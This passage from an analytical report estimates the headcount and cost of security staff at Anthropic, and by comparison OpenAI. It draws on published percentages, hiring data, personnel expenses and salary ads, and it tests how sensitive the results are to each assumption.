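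OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Tetley (2026) took these numbers from the Financial Times, which cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge.

| Developer | Total headcount | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 940 | End of 2024 | Stated by the company |
| Anthropic | 4,747 | June 2026 | Inferred by Revelio Labs |
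| Anthropic | About 5,300 | September 30, 2026 | Stated by the company |
| OpenAI | About 4,500 | March 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | About 8,000 | End of 2026 | A plan, from the same sources |

### Turning Anthropic's old percentages into people

Multiplying these totals by the two percentages Anthropic has published gives a range for its security headcount. Revelio Labs puts Anthropic at 1,929 people in June 2025. If it was still counting 43% too many, the true number was about 1,350. The 5.2% of employees in security and security-adjacent roles in May 2025 was therefore about 70 to 100 people. By the same method, the 8% from May 2024 was about 60 to 80.

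Anthropic probably didn't cut its security staff when their share of headcount fell from 8% to 5.2%. By Revelio Labs' count, the company grew by 88% between June 2024 and June 2025. If the two percentages used the same definition, the number of security staff rose by about 22%, because 1.88 × 5.2 / 8 = 1.22. An overcount by the same proportion in both years would not change this result.

Core staff were only part of that group. In early 2024, when former employee Jeffrey Ladish described a security team of "a few dozen", Anthropic had perhaps 560 to 800 employees. If a few dozen means 36, the team was 4.5–6.4% of the company, or 56–80% of the 8% that Anthropic reported three months later. If core staff made up the same proportion of the 5.2% in May 2025, they were roughly 3–4% of the company. The team was about to expand in early 2024, so core staff may have been a larger part of the 8% by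 the time Anthropic reported it.

Applying even this share to the company today would be risky, because most of its employees are new. Even if nobody left, about three quarters of the 5,300 have joined since mid-2025. Investor Paul Kedrosky put median tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The current share therefore depends mostly on how many of the newcomers work in security.

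Sales hiring has probably lowered security's share of headcount. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year. If security kept its proportion of the other openings, its share of all openings would have fallen from 5.2% to about 4.3%. The effect on the existing workforce looks smaller. 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news article about Anthropic's own employment study, reports that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees. If security kept its proportion of technical staff, its share of all employees would have fallen from 5.2% to about 4.8%.

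Some evidence also suggests that security hiring has kept pace with other hiring. Anthropic opened 2,367 job postings in 2025 and 422 a month in the first half of 2026, according to Revelio Labs. Huxiu reported 14 insider-threat postings in 2025 and 33 in 2026. These would be about 0.6% of all postings in 2025 and, if Anthropic kept opening 422 a month until November, 0.7% in 2026. Insider-threat postings therefore grew 2.4-fold, only slightly faster than Anthropic's total postings. Insider threat is one small speciality, so this is weak evidence about the rest of security.

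An assumed range of 3–10% for the newcomers allows for both possibilities. The low end assumes sales and other departments crowded out security hiring. The high end is the top of the range Anthropic once expected to need, and might be realistic if its 2026 security effort led to many permanent hires.

### What does a security employee cost?

Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reported. If Revelio Labs' counts for December and June are right, the company averaged about 3,940 employees over those six months, so each cost about $1.6 million a year. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) gives a compatible figure of more than $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year.

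Anthropic's stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so it made up at least 60% of personnel expenses in the latter period. Other personnel expenses came to at most $1.25 billion, or about $640,000 a year per employee.

OpenAI's accounts for its British subsidiary show even higher costs. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports total staff costs of £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards, for an average of 110 people. In an office this small, a few very highly paid researchers could raise the average to that level even if security engineers earned much less.

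Security staff probably cost less than the average employee at Anthropic too. The company advertised $320,000 to $405,000 for a threat intelligence engineer in November 2026. Assuming taxes, benefits, tools and office space add 40% to the midpoint, the total is about $510,000 before shares. A range of $0.5 million to $1 million per person is reasonable for cash costs and a modest share award, but it could be too low if security staff receive share awards as large as other employees'.

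Whether to count share awards as security spending depends on what the estimate is for. They are a real cost to the company's other shareholders, and a rival recruiting the same engineer would have to offer something comparable. But if the share price doubles, an award of the same number of shares costs twice as much in the accounts without adding any protection, so cash costs are the better measure for tracking a company's effort over time.

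### The estimate for Anthropic

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total headcount, September 2026 | 5,300 | Stated by Anthropic |
| Total headcount, mid-2025 | 1,350 | Inferred from Revelio Labs and the filing |
| Share in security and security-adjacent roles, May 2025 | 5.2% | Stated by Anthropic |
| Share of later hires in those roles | 3–10% | Assumed |
| Core staff as a proportion of that group | 56–80% | Inferred from Ladish's account |
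| Annual cost per person | $0.5–1.6 million | Low end assumed, high end inferred |

The 5.2% equals about 70 people in mid-2025. Anthropic then added 3,950 employees. On these assumptions, between 119 and 395 of them went into security or security-adjacent roles. The extended headcount is therefore about 190 to 465, or 3.6–8.8% of the company. Multiplying by the proportion of core staff gives 105 to 370 people, or 2–7%.

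At $0.5 million each, 105 people would cost about $50 million a year, and at $1.6 million each, 370 people would cost about $590 million. The top figure is more than 11 times the bottom one, so this estimate is less precise than the round-number example, even though two of its six inputs come from Anthropic. The example did not account for the high cost of shares or the difference between core and extended headcount.

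The published figures don't set a firm minimum. If only 1% of the newcomers had gone into security, Anthropic would have had as few as 60 core staff, though that seems unlikely given how many security jobs it advertised.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI appears not to have published the share of its staff who work on security. If its core share were 2–7%, like Anthropic's, it would have had 90 to 315 core security staff in March 2026 and would have 160 to 560 once it reached 8,000 employees. These figures show what a similar company of OpenAI's size might have, and are too speculative for ranking the two companies. A spending estimate would be very weak evidence about OpenAI because it would combine Anthropic's share, a headcount total from unnamed sources and an assumed cost.

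The 250 or more people in OpenAI's security sprint would be 3–6% of the company, depending on how much it had grown by then. That is close to the range for Anthropic, but it doesn't narrow the estimate of security headcount because the sprint included people who weren't security staff.

An estimate for Google DeepMind or xAI would need more than a reliable total, because neither appears to have published a security share and both can use security staff who work for a parent company. Allocating part of the parent's security budget by headcount or by computing wouldn't solve this, because the two methods gave answers that differed by a factor of eight in the earlier invented example. That difference is larger than any single unknown causes for Anthropic.

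### Which unknown matters most?

Changing one input at a time shows where better information would help. The starting point below is 5,300 employees, an extended share of 5.2%, two thirds of the people in that share in core roles, and a yearly cost of $1 million per core employee. This gives 184 core staff and $184 million a year.

| Unknown | Values tried | Annual cost | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
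| Cost per person | $0.5 million or $1.6 million | $92–294 million | 3.2 |
| Date of the share (how many newcomers went into security) | 3% or 10% | $126–310 million | 2.5 |
| Definition | Core at 56% of the group, or the whole group | $154–276 million | 1.8 |
| Coverage, if the number comes from profiles | A search finds 60% or 90% of the team | $110–166 million | 1.5 |
| Total headcount | 4,747 or 5,300 | $165–184 million | 1.1 |

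Cost per person affects the spending range most. The largest source of uncertainty about headcount is the age of the 5.2% figure. Anthropic could remove most of that uncertainty by publishing the same percentage for 2026 and stating whom it includes.

Uncertainty about total headcount hardly affects the estimate for Anthropic because the filing gives a recent figure. It matters more for OpenAI, where using 8,000 employees instead of 4,500 changes any estimate by a factor of 1.8. The table omits shared parent-company staff because Anthropic has no parent company.

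If safeguards staff may be counted, the choice of definition could be the largest source of uncertainty in the table, because including them helped to quadruple the headcount in the earlier worked example. A researcher can remove that uncertainty by choosing one definition and keeping to it, but people outside Anthropic still wouldn't know how many security engineers it hired last year.

### Does the estimate fit the other evidence?

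Counting professional profiles would be a good independent test, but Revelio Labs' public breakdown has only three departments, none of them security. It puts 29% of Anthropic's staff in engineering, while Anthropic's own study classes 56% as technical. If the classification of engineers can differ that much, a profile count of security staff is useful only when the researcher has read each profile.

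If Anthropic has 105 to 370 security staff and a search can find 60–90% of them, it should turn up roughly 60 to 330 profiles. A careful search that found only 30 would suggest that the estimate is too high or that Anthropic's security staff are unusually hard to find. Finding 450 would show that the estimate is too low, unless many of the profiles were out of date.

Anthropic's temporary reassignment of roughly 150 engineers looks large beside any team in this range. Revelio Labs counted about 4,000 employees at the company at the end of March 2026, so a core share of 2–7% would have been 80 to 280 people. The 150 engineers would have equalled more than half of a permanent team of 280, or nearly twice a team of 80. Even if only a third of them worked on security and the rest on reliability and privacy, they would have enlarged the security team by 18–63%. This fits Anthropic's statement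 that its defences were falling behind, but it doesn't help much to narrow the range.

The structure of Anthropic's security organisation slightly favours the lower half of the range. Its guide for job candidates describes about ten security teams, which would average about ten people each if the total were 105 and 37 if it were 370. Anthropic has published the planned size of only one team, which was to have four to six engineers. However, large departments often contain small specialist teams, and the guide is undated.

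### What the staff estimate leaves out

The range of $50 million to $600 million covers people and their tools. It excludes outside guards, specialised hardware, secure buildings and the computing used to monitor AI models. Some of these could cost more than the staff.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times its personnel expenses, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI has estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. If Anthropic monitored at that rate, and the monitored activity made up a tenth of its computing and infrastructure spending, monitoring would cost about $360 million a year at the first-half pace. That is about twice the $184 million for staff in the starting case, though only part of it would count as security spending.

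AI agents also make headcount a poorer guide to the amount of security work. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. If security staff used them at the average rate, a team of 184 would have directed agents for as many hours as about 1,100 full-time employees work. An agent hour isn't equivalent to a human hour, and people have to check the results. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. A security team that checks its agents' work properly can therefore still run short of people.

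### Why comparisons with other industries mislead

Surveys of security budgets in other industries usually report spending as a share of revenue or of the IT budget. Both ratios work fairly well for a bank or a retailer but give strange results for an AI developer.

Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to $6.6 million a year later. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) compares ten large US technology and media companies, of which the chipmaker Nvidia has the highest figure, at $7.2 million. In the starting case, Anthropic spends about $35,000 on security staff for each of its employees, which would be 2.5% of revenue at the 2025 level and 0.5% at the 2026 level. A survey that measures this spending as a share of revenue would therefore show a drop of four fifths, even if spending per employee had not changed.

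Measuring security spending as a share of the IT budget is misleading for a different reason. An ordinary company buys computers to support its business, while Anthropic uses most of its computing to make and run its product. If companies normally spent 10% of their IT budgets on security (an invented figure), the same share of Anthropic's computing bill would be about $1.8 billion a year, three times the top of the staff estimate. That would be a poor target, because doubling the size of a rented cluster doesn't double the number of people needed to control who can log in.

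The mismatch may grow. Fried reports that Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments, or about $120 million per employee. Mowshowitz's figure is higher, at roughly $800 billion, possibly because it includes a SpaceX deal worth up to $120.5 billion that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. On either figure, spending on security staff will look tiny next to spending on computing, whether or not there are enough staff.

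Security's share of employees is a fairer basis for comparison if both companies use the same definition. But a share that is normal for a company with 50,000 employees could leave a much smaller AI developer with too few specialists.
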